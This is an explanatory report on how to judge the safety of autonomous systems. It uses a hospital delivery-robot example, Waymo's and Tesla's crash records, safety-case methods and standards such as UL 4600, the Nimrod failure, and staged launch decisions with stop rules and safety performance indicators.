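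A larger fleet does not solve this problem. Suppose the hospital's wireless network fails once a year and the robots then block the corridors. The trial was equal to about six days of full service, so it had less than a 2% chance of including a network failure. With 400 robots instead of 40, the hospital could complete 875,000 trips in less than four months, but it would probably not see a network failure in that time either. The evidence about this hazard depends on how many network failures the hospital observes, and it can observe more by switching the network off on purpose.

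### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the largest driverless record for which mileage and crash data are public. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

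| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals come from an exact calculation on those counts. This calculation treats the human rate as known, which is reasonable because that rate is based on billions of miles.

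These differences are very large, and chance cannot explain them. They have also lasted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found an 80% reduction in crashes with injuries.

People outside the cars seem to benefit too. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common than with human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less common. The data show no sign that risk has shifted to pedestrians, as Koopman and Widen worry it could, but they don't list smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, separately.

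Rear-end crashes with injuries fell the least, by 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. The figures do not show which vehicle hit the other.

Waymo's record also shows why minor crashes are an unreliable guide to severe ones. If its injury crashes had been serious as often as those of human drivers, it would have had about ten serious crashes instead of three. Another system could have more serious crashes than this method predicts.

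Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo had no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction. Waymo (2026) estimated that a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance, so typical drivers would have a 30% chance of having none.

### Is the human baseline fair?

The human figures come from police-reported crashes and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. These adjustments matter because risk varies widely by road type. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest.

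Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that it is unfair to compare Waymo with human driving in general, because its cars have mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo largely addresses this by comparing its cars with human drivers on similar roads. But Liu is right that the results cannot show how the cars would perform on fast rural roads. The cars also drive only where the company has already mapped the roads (Quartz, 2026).

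Police don't hear about every crash involving a human driver. Waymo assumes that 32% of crashes with any injury go unreported and raises the human figure to match. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

Koopman also points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is with nobody in the car, so there are fewer people to injure. This probably accounts for some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it. Empty cars can still hit pedestrians, and their airbags still deploy, yet crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

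The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it cannot produce a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In the earlier illustration, careful drivers caused a third fewer deaths per mile than average. If the same were true of injury crashes, Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 73%.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% less frequent than for recent models with modern safety equipment. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference, although the study did not compare Waymo's system with a person driving the same car. Waymo, which has an interest in the result, worked on the study with the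 insurer Swiss Re.

Other critics focus on what outsiders can check. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should include details of how remote staff help the cars. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance follows good industry practice, but that finding doesn't show how often the staff prevented a crash. Liu also wants raw data and controlled experiments. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so others can repeat the comparison but can't examine the driving between crashes.

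None of these objections comes close to explaining the difference in injuries. Even after Waymo's adjustments for location and road type, the human injury rate would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to be only as safe as human drivers on that measure. It is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of streets, though this doesn't settle whether they are safe enough.

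### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles, although Zipper notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used these figures to calculate a death rate, which was higher than that of average American drivers.

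The calculation is correct, but two events are too few to support a conclusion. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, or from a sixth of the national rate to five times it. The comparison also mixes deaths with vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics count one death, but both cars have been in a fatal crash. Counting every fatal crash that involved a Waymo therefore tends to make the company look worse than a consistent measure would.

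Waymo's newer figures narrow the range but don't settle the question. The serious injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes Waymo counted in it were fatal. Three in 271.3 million miles would be about 1.1 per 100 million, the same as the national death rate in 2025, and two would be about 0.7. A fleet with two deaths needs to drive 572 million miles to show that it is no worse than the national average. Waymo drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would need another year and a half without a third death. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

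Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less informative than the second, because many such crashes start with something the software is designed not to do, such as speeding. Neither result would reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a computer would cause. Together with the drop in serious injuries, the simulations make a lower death rate likely, but they do not prove it.

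### Tesla's shorter record

There is much less evidence for Tesla's driverless service. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported in September 2026 that, according to Tesla, the service had driven one million miles without supervision. Waymo had driven 271 times as far by June. Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

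Even if no one died in Tesla's million miles, they would rule out only death rates above about 300 per 100 million miles, roughly 270 times the national average. Waymo's human benchmark for serious-injury crashes in Austin is 0.17 per million miles, so a fleet of average drivers would have an 84% chance of driving a million miles there without one. Miles driven with a supervisor in the car cannot make up for the shortage of unsupervised miles, because the supervisor may have prevented crashes that would otherwise have been counted.

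## Building and challenging a safety case

The hospital would need three years of injury-free trips to show by testing alone that its robots stay within the limit of one injury a year. But it has other evidence, such as the robots' low speed, their bumpers and the laser scanner's stopping rule. A safety case combines this kind of evidence with test results in a single argument that other people can check.

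### The parts of a case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, define the main parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. Evidence is the factual material that supports the claim, and the argument is the explanation of why that evidence is enough. A claim treated as true without justification is an assumption. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) gives test results, monitoring reports and code reviews as examples of evidence. It also adds context, meaning the conditions in which the claims are supposed to hold.

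The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Loba and colleagues stress that a safety case has to do more than collect the documents that safety work produces. The hospital could fill a folder with crossing reports, wiring diagrams and brake certificates without explaining why they show that the corridor is safe for a patient on crutches.

Many teams draw the case as a tree using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A reviewer can quickly spot a claim with nothing beneath it. However, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that GSN offers limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. For example, a box labelled "crossing tests" looks the same whether it represents 30 crossings or 30,000.

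### Where the practice came from

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (*Safety Cases*) trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Kelly (*Introduction to Safety Cases*, 2011) links its spread to a series of accidents, including the fire at the Windscale nuclear site, the Clapham rail crash and the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died in 1988. These industries already had safety standards, but many were prescriptive codes that specified what to build. A company could follow the code without working out how its own platform might catch fire. Under a safety-case regime, the company has to explain why its own installation is safe. British rules for railways and defence adopted the same approach.

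In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on everyday reasoning to make the argument an explicit part of the safety case. They also wanted engineers to build the case alongside the system and keep it up to date, because a case written at the end comes too late to influence the design.

### A fragment for the hospital

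Here is one branch of the hospital's case, from the top claim down to a single piece of evidence:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | This version of the robot is acceptably safe for deliveries on the adult wards |
| Context | 40 robots make 800 trips a day; "acceptably safe" means within the hospital's two limits |
| Claim about one limit | The expected number of injuries is no more than one a year |
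| Claim about one hazard | Robots make harmful contact in fewer than 1 in 40,000 encounters with patients on crutches or walking frames |
| Argument | Harmful contact requires the brakes to fail, or the scanner to miss the patient and the bumper to fail as well |
| Claims about the parts | The scanner misses fewer than 1 patient in 1,000; the bumper fails less than once in 500 contacts; the brakes fail less than once in a million encounters |
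| Assumption | The scanner and the bumper fail independently |
| Evidence for the scanner claim | The scanner detected a dummy on crutches in all of 3,000 crossings |

If the assumption and the claims about the parts are true, harmful contact happens fewer than 3 times in a million encounters, which is below the limit of 1 in 40,000, or 25 in a million.

The argument greatly reduces the testing needed. The 3,000 crossings are enough to support the scanner claim at 95% confidence, and 1,500 successful contacts would be enough for the bumper claim. Testing for harmful contact directly would take about 120,000 crossings. But the hospital has to rely on the assumption of independence. It also has to rely on the brake supplier, because testing the brakes three million times is impractical. UL (2023) says that companies that build vehicles from other firms' parts must confirm those firms' safety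 arguments, which makes sense for robots too.

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a nurse's report that a robot has knocked away a patient's crutch. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false.

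A physiotherapist might raise an undercutting defeater against the assumption that the scanner and bumper fail independently. Patients swing their crutches ahead of them, so a thin rubber tip is sometimes the first thing to reach the robot. The scanner may miss the tip, and the bumper, which the manufacturer tested only against a dummy's leg, may not register such a light touch. Separate wiring doesn't prevent this, because the same object can cause both safeguards to fail.

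Suppose the tip comes first in one encounter in 50. In those encounters, the scanner misses it once in 100 times, and the bumper then fails half the time. The rate of harmful contact is

1/50 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1 in 10,000.

With 20,000 encounters a year, that would mean two injuries from this hazard alone, twice the hospital's limit for all hazards together. The evidence would probably not have revealed the problem, because a scanner that missed only one patient in 5,000 overall would have a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 crossings without a miss.

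The manufacturer could respond by fitting a second scanner near the floor and testing crossings in which the crutch comes first. Other causes account for 3 of the 25 harmful contacts allowed per million encounters, which leaves 22. The crutch comes first in 20,000 of each million encounters, so the robot is allowed harmful contact in about 1 in 900 of these. About 2,700 crossings without harmful contact would support that figure, and the manufacturer could complete them in four days. The case would then contain a new claim and new evidence, along with a new assumption that the crutch comes first in only 1 in 50 encounters. Nurses could check this assumption by watching the corridor.

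### What the standards require

UL 4600 requires a safety case that covers almost everything relevant to safety. The standard includes long lists of prompts covering topics that authors might overlook. Developers must keep a hazard log but may use any reasonable method to find hazards.

Underwriters Laboratories (2020), which publishes UL 4600, states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover acceptable risk levels or ethical release decisions. Two hospitals could therefore both conform, even if one set a limit of one injury a year and the other a limit of ten. Conformity is evidence that the safety argument is reasonably complete and well formed, but a reader still has to look up the limit to know how safe the product has to be.

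UL 4600 also sets no minimum number of test miles. According to UL, the developer must argue in the safety case that it has done enough analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and safe public road testing for the first vehicle and for every software update. This is sensible because no company could drive enough miles before launch to prove much about deaths, but it leaves the company to judge how much testing is enough.

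The third edition, released in March 2023, extended the standard's framework to driverless trucks and defined more precisely one form of safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim still holds. It also added requirements on how a vehicle behaves after an incident.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) gives more guidance on engineering. It applies to cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (level 3) and to cars that need no human backup (level 4). Its 158 pages cover design, testing and operation after launch. It has a section on defining risk acceptance criteria, which UL 4600 leaves out, and gives numerical examples. It also sets out a layered structure for the safety case and includes an annex on AI. Some of the guidance covers matters outside the car, such as instructions for emergency crews and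 the organisation of a robotaxi service.

Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, recommend using the two standards together, with UL 4600 providing the framework for the argument and ISO/TS 5083 the principles for design and testing. Even together, they would not have applied to the test drive that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, because UL 4600 does not cover road testing and ISO/TS 5083 does not cover safety during development. ISO/TS 5083 also exempts any system that was in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025. ISO already lists it for revision.

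### Learned components

An engineer can inspect the scanner's simple rule, but not the learned software that recognises people in the robot's camera images. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a learned sensor therefore bases confidence on both how the developer built the component and how it performed in real and simulated trials. The first of these covers the data, the training process and performance. A separate template covers safety monitors, which check the component while it is working.

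For the hospital's camera software, the claims might look like this:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training images represent the people on the wards | Counts of crutches, wheelchairs, hospital gowns and dim corridors | All the images came from one brightly lit hospital |
| Training | The developer trained and selected the model properly | Records of the data, settings and versions used | Some test images were also in the training set |
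| Performance limits | The software misses no more than 1 person in 200 in normal ward lighting | Results for each group of patients and each level of light | Few of the test images show people lying on the floor |
| Monitoring | The robot slows down when the camera becomes unreliable | Tests with a dirty lens, darkness and glare | The monitor uses the same faulty image |

The monitoring template has three guards, one each for the environment, the component's health and the system's behaviour. In the hospital, the first could check that the corridor is bright enough, the second that the camera is still sending new images, and the third that the robot isn't about to drive into something the scanner has detected. The template also requires recovery actions, because detecting a dark corridor is of little use if the robot then stops in front of a fire door.

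The third guard is the most valuable because it does not depend on the camera. If the case relies on the scanner to prevent collisions, the camera software can have a fairly modest target, such as missing no more than 1 person in 200. If the camera alone had to meet the limit of 1 in 40,000, the developer would have to show that it almost never misses anyone in a building full of people it has not seen before.

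An update can undermine any of these claims. Bloomfield and colleagues include a template for arguing that a planned change is adequate and that the developer will implement and deploy it correctly. If the developer retrains the model on more pictures of wheelchairs, the results for wheelchairs may improve while the results for crutches get worse, so the developer has to repeat the crutch tests too.

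### Who checks the case

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor mainly audits the case for completeness and traceability. Experts on the development team do the detailed technical review, which the standard calls self-assessment.

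So "independently assessed" may mean less than a reader expects. In the hospital, an assessor could confirm that the crutch hazard has a requirement, that the requirement has a test and that the test has a report, even if the manufacturer had tested the bumper only against a leg. To find that problem, somebody has to ask whether the test supports the claim, and a physiotherapist may be better at this than an auditor.

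The public also learns little from a conformity statement. The developer doesn't have to show the case to anyone outside the company, and the assessor reports how far the case meets the standard without disclosing its contents. UL recommends an independent third-party assessor, although it also sells such assessments. An outside assessor has less reason to protect the launch date, but a company that chooses and pays the assessor can still favour a lenient one.

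Waymo separates the people who write its safety case from those whose work it describes. Favarò and colleagues report that the writing team's leaders are certified safety experts who did not develop or carry out the company's safety methods. The owners of the methods then check that the case describes them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This is a good way to stop engineers from assessing their own work. But everyone involved works for Waymo, which has an interest in launching.

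*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to grade such a case. Assessors give each claim one score for procedural support (whether the company has a proper process) and another for implementation support (whether staff follow it). They grade the status of the evidence separately. Suppose the hospital claims that dirt never blinds the scanners. A written instruction to clean them every morning is procedural support, and a cleaning log is implementation support. If the log stops in March, only the implementation score should fall. The scores are mainly for internal use, and Schnelle and colleagues say they are not conclusive on their own.

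### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister the government asked to investigate, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

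BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says it cost several hundred thousand pounds. Yet 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, remained open or lacked proper safeguards. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could reach hot pipes. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

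According to the Review's summary, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence by 2006 because the aircraft were ageing, their maintenance problems were growing, and the air force was using them more heavily. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to see as normal.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems across military safety cases. Many were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and went unread. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

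Haddon-Cave nevertheless considered safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written in-house by the armed forces and their regulator, with a major role for front-line crews. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. His *Nimrod Review* (2009), a statement from that December, records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

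The hospital can follow both Haddon-Cave's advice and Waymo's practice if it separates contributing knowledge from giving approval. Haddon-Cave wants the people closest to the system to help write the case, whereas Waymo keeps the owners of its methods from writing it. Nurses, porters and maintenance staff know things that no consultant will find in the documents, so they should help write the case and be able to read it. The manufacturer's engineers should correct factual mistakes but should not have the final say on whether their own tests are good enough.

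### Confirmation bias

The best-known criticism of the method is Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises one of her main objections as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. Someone asked to argue that a robot is safe will naturally collect successful tests, and may overlook hazards, such as crutch tips, that someone looking for ways it could hurt a patient might ask about. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

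Diagrams can make the problem worse. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings that were yards long and warns of "false comfort in complexity". He also commends Kelly's warning that colourful diagrams can make authors and readers overconfident.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that Leveson usefully describes the limits of safety cases but does not show that they fail, and that published North Sea data do not support her criticism. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers always leave the safety case until the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

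People asked to justify a conclusion may overlook evidence against it, so the best response is to have someone argue for the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a counter case, which tries to refute the claim. At a hospital preparing to launch robots, for example, two nurses and an engineer could spend a week writing the best argument that the robots will injure more than one person a year. They should have access to the test records and should not report to anyone responsible for the launch. The team that wrote the main case would then have to answer each point with evidence, a change to the robot or a narrower claim.

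Recording defeaters in the case also lets later readers see which doubts the authors considered and how they answered them. Waymo's template has a column for the limits of each claim and another for counterarguments, where authors state the alternatives to their approach and why they rejected them. Authors can still choose weak objections, so it helps to ask outsiders for objections before showing them the authors' list.

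### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Supporters of safety cases often point to offshore oil. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and ceased after safety cases became compulsory there. This is encouraging, but it compares one industry before and after a disaster that changed much else too. Chance could also play a part, since an industry averaging one major accident every ten years would have a 14% chance of going 20 years without one even if nothing improved.

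Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They found very little systematic research, and the main review relied on existing literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. Habli and colleagues regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They say better studies are rare because companies keep their cases private and no company wants to pay for two safety programmes on the same product just to compare them.

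Few other safety activities have better evidence behind them than safety cases do, so it is most useful to compare safety cases with the alternatives. The main alternative is a prescriptive standard, which specifies what to build and how to test it. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons* observes that traditional engineers have highly detailed standards for particular products, while software standards mostly cover the development process and contain almost nothing about the product.

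Detailed standards work well for products that engineers understand. If long experience shows how thick a boiler wall has to be, it is wasteful for every manufacturer to argue the point again. An inspector can also measure a wall far more easily than judge an argument. But nobody has enough experience with hospital robots to write a complete list of rules, and a checklist written for trolleys would not mention a camera that fails to recognise people in gowns. Rules can also be counterproductive. Zotov describes a regulation that seemed sensible, but concentrating the available water where it mattered would have worked much better.

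The hospital can use both approaches. It should apply existing rules for batteries, electrical safety and emergency stops, and use arguments only for the parts that have no good rules yet.

### Grading confidence

Readers of a safety case need to know which claims are strong and which are weak, as most cases contain both. One proposal is to give each claim a probability and calculate the confidence in the top claim. Suppose the top claim depends on 20 others, each with 95% confidence. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. If the only doubt is a shared mistake that would make all 20 false, the chance is 95%. The result depends almost entirely on how the doubts are related, which is usually the hardest thing to estimate.

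*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of the techniques usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Bloomfield and colleagues also treat calculating confidence as a research topic and expect assessors to rely on qualitative judgement in many situations.

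Simple grades are more useful for deciding what to do next. The hospital might grade the scanner claim "strong" and the assumption of independence "weak", then spend the next week testing crutch tips instead of running another thousand ordinary crossings. It should not average the grades, because strong evidence about the brakes does not reduce the risk to a patient whose crutch the scanner misses.

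The reviewers need testing too. Before the review, someone outside the team could plant ten mistakes in a copy of the case, such as a test report for an older version of the robot or a hazard with no requirement. If the reviewers find six of the ten, along with nine real mistakes, they have probably found about 60% of the real ones, which would put the total at about 15 and leave six undiscovered. This estimate is rough, and will be too low if the planted mistakes are easier to find than the real ones. Even so, the hospital would know that the review had probably missed some real mistakes, and could ask for a second review before anyone signs.

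## Making the decision and limiting the launch

The robots' manufacturer fitted a second scanner near the floor and completed 2,700 crossings in which a dummy's crutch reached the robot first, with no harmful contact. The robots also passed the medicine drawer and wheel lock tests. The hospital then ran the 50 unannounced emergency drills, switching off the wireless network for ten of them. In two of those ten, a robot stood in the corridor while a cardiac arrest team squeezed past it. Passing required that no team slow down, so this hazard is still open.

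Somebody has to decide whether to launch anyway. Waymo has described how it makes such decisions, and its *Safe to Deploy* says that no other driverless-car company has made as much detail public.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release. Six measure how the car drives, and the other six mainly concern whether the company has finished its safety work:

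| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| **How the car drives** | |
| Collision avoidance | How the car compares with a model of a sober, attentive driver when someone else causes a conflict |
| Predicted collisions | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving, compared with target rates |
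| Road rules | Scores in test scenarios, and how often the car breaks important rules |
| Vulnerable road users | All the results involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | How many of the foreseeable dangerous situations the tests cover, and how often new ones turn up |
| **Whether the safety work is complete** | |
| System safety | Whether staff have analysed the hazards and verified the resulting requirements |
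| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and how much harm that could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and how risky the exceptions are |
| Severity of bugs | Whether staff have rated each bug by its worst plausible result and dealt with it |
| Risk management | Whether each remaining risk above "very low" has approval and a deadline |
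| Field safety | Whether monitoring of the live service can find new dangers and trigger action |

A release needs both performance and completion criteria because either can look good while the other is poor. A car might do well in every simulated crash while dozens of its requirements have no test. A high completion figure, as with Aurora's 99% complete safety case, does not show how dangerous the unfinished part is.

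The collision estimate has to be a prediction because the new version has not yet carried passengers. Waymo combines crashes and near misses from testing and earlier service with simulations of how they could have turned out. Reviewers then consider how confident they are in the gap between the car and human drivers, whether the new version is better than the last one, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounters. The result is a number, so the company can later check it against what happens on the road.

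None of the twelve criteria rewards a fast or comfortable ride, although impeded progress includes trips the car could not finish.

### Who decides

Each method has an owner, a specialist who proposes its targets and writes a report on how the candidate performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which has already approved the targets, then approves or rejects the release.

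New measures are informational at first and become part of the formal review only after staff have gained experience with them. Separate reviews assess whether the company is ready to operate the service and handle incidents, for example when it expands from city streets to freeways.

This is a sensible procedure, but outsiders can't check how strictly Waymo applies it, because the targets are not public and all three groups work for the company. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators will have to discuss more precisely which measures to use, and then agree on minimum benchmarks. They also warn that the twelve criteria are not enough on their own, because the results depend on processes and tools the paper does not describe.

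### Hard gates and judgement

A hard gate is a condition that blocks a launch if the system fails it, no matter how good the other results are. None of Waymo's twelve criteria is a formal gate, but single events have led the company to block or restrict releases.

Judgement is useful because tests can give wrong results. Suppose each of twelve tests has a 5% chance of failing an acceptable system. If the errors are independent and every test is a gate, the system has a 46% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95^12). Allowing one retest of each failed test reduces this to 3%, but it also makes bad systems more likely to pass. A system that fails a particular test half the time would pass it 75% of the time with a retest.

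Gates can also keep a worse version in use. If an update halves the number of near misses with pedestrians but slightly increases strandings, a gate on strandings would leave the older, more dangerous software on the road. This argument does not apply to a first launch, where the alternative is usually that people keep doing the job.

A committee that can excuse any failure will sometimes excuse one that should have stopped the launch. When a system passes eleven tests and fails the twelfth, the failure looks like an exception, especially when the launch date is close. A gate, which is a requirement the committee can't waive, takes that choice away from people under pressure, and an outsider can check whether the company enforced it. Gates also suit harms that good results elsewhere should not offset, such as a car driving past a bus while children are getting off.

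It is probably best to make a few criteria gates and leave the rest to the board's judgement. A condition should be a gate if a single failure would be unacceptable and the test is reliable enough. For other criteria, the board can weigh a missed target against the remaining evidence, as long as it records its reasons. In the hospital, the board could use its judgement about a completion rate of 98.9% instead of 99% if the extra failures were late blankets. Both of the hospital's safety limits are gates because, under the agreed wording, a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other.

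### Approval with conditions

A board that can only say yes or no will often face two bad options. Waymo's Safety Board also decides how the launch will happen, and Favarò and colleagues describe four controls it can use:

- **Operating domain.** The board can leave out conditions in which it has less confidence, such as denser fog.
- **Phased rollout.** The new version reaches the fleet gradually, following a plan set in advance, with extra monitoring at the start.
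- **Mileage.** A maximum for the whole fleet limits how much exposure the public has to the new version.
- **Location.** The board can allow more miles in one city than another, because "rain" may mean a shower in one and a downpour in the other.

Location limits can be coarse. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 but had offered freeway rides in only five of them.

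A mileage cap is especially useful when the predicted crash rate is too low. Suppose a company expects one serious crash per 50 million miles and caps the first stage at 5 million miles, so it expects 0.1 serious crashes in that stage. If the true rate is ten times as high, the capped stage would have one serious crash on average, while a fleet that went straight to 100 million miles would have 20.

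The cap works best with a stop rule, a commitment made in advance to pause the launch if a particular event occurs. Waymo's field safety staff can suspend all or part of the service, but the paper gives no figures for when they would. Without a figure, the people running a launch have to decide during an incident whether it is serious enough to pause the launch, and each hour of delay makes continuing look more normal.

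### The decision on the robots

The robots have met their functional targets and most of their safety conditions, but they failed the gate for the blocked-corridor hazard, so the hospital can't launch all 40 on the wards. Refusing any launch would avoid that hazard, but porters would continue pushing heavy trolleys, and the hospital would learn nothing more about how the robots behave in daily work.

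A restricted launch is better if the hospital can remove the open hazard from the operating domain. Suppose two adult wards have rear doors on a service corridor that emergency teams don't use. The hospital could approve the following:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Version | The current software, with both scanners |
| Number of robots | 5 of the 40 |
| Routes | The service corridor and service lift, as far as the rear doors of two adult wards |
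| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with a porter on the route who can release the brakes and push a robot aside |
| Duration | 5,000 trips, or about 50 days |
| Immediate stop | One injury, or one delay to an emergency team |
| Stop for review | The tenth time a robot blocks a corridor for more than a minute |

Before signing, the hospital should ask the emergency teams whether they ever use the service corridor, and check their answer against last year's calls. If they use it whenever the main lift is busy, the restriction does not remove the hazard.

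The rule of stopping after one injury would rarely stop an acceptable fleet. At the hospital's limit of one injury per 292,000 trips, there is a 1.7% chance of an injury in 5,000 trips. The rule has a 95% chance of stopping robots with the highest injury rate that the first trial could not rule out, but only a 16% chance of stopping a fleet that would injure ten people a year at full size. A launch without injuries would therefore not show that the robots meet the injury limit, and the hospital would still have to rely on the safety case for that.

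Blocked corridors are common enough to provide more information. Suppose robots blocked a corridor for more than a minute five times in the original 5,000 trips, so the hospital predicts five more. If the prediction is right, there is a 3% chance of ten or more blockages. That chance rises to 54% if the true rate is twice as high as predicted, and to 93% if it is three times as high.

Permission ends after 5,000 trips even if nothing has gone wrong. Otherwise a temporary launch could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

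In the meantime, the manufacturer can change the software so that a robot that loses the network drives to the nearest alcove by itself. The hospital should then repeat all 50 drills with the network off. Even 50 perfect drills would rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 17, which is far too high for cardiac arrest calls. The hospital could also send the robots test alarms at random times, without sending a team, and record whether they clear the way within 20 seconds. Six hundred alarms without a failure would lower the limit to 1 in 200. This would take 50 days, with 12 short interruptions a day. The robots should receive some of these alarms with the network off, since that is when they failed.

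### Checking the predictions

Unlike a general performance figure, a safety performance indicator belongs to a particular claim in the safety case and has a level at which somebody must act. The hospital might use these during the restricted launch:

| Claim | Indicator | Prediction | Action level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanners detect patients on crutches | Times a bumper touches one of these patients | Fewer than 1 | 2 |
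| Robots clear the way for an emergency | Failures in 600 test alarms | 0 | 1 |
| Robots rarely block corridors | Blockages of more than a minute | 5 | 10 |
| A crutch comes first in 1 encounter in 50 | Cases among 300 patients on crutches whom nurses watch passing trolleys on the wards | 6 | 11 |

The last indicator checks an assumption that the robots will depend on when they move to the main wards. Nurses can collect the data without a robot, before anyone is at risk.

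Staff should also investigate results that are much better than predicted. If the hospital expects five blockages, the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. The robots may have improved, but it is more likely that the log is broken or that a porter is moving them without reporting it.

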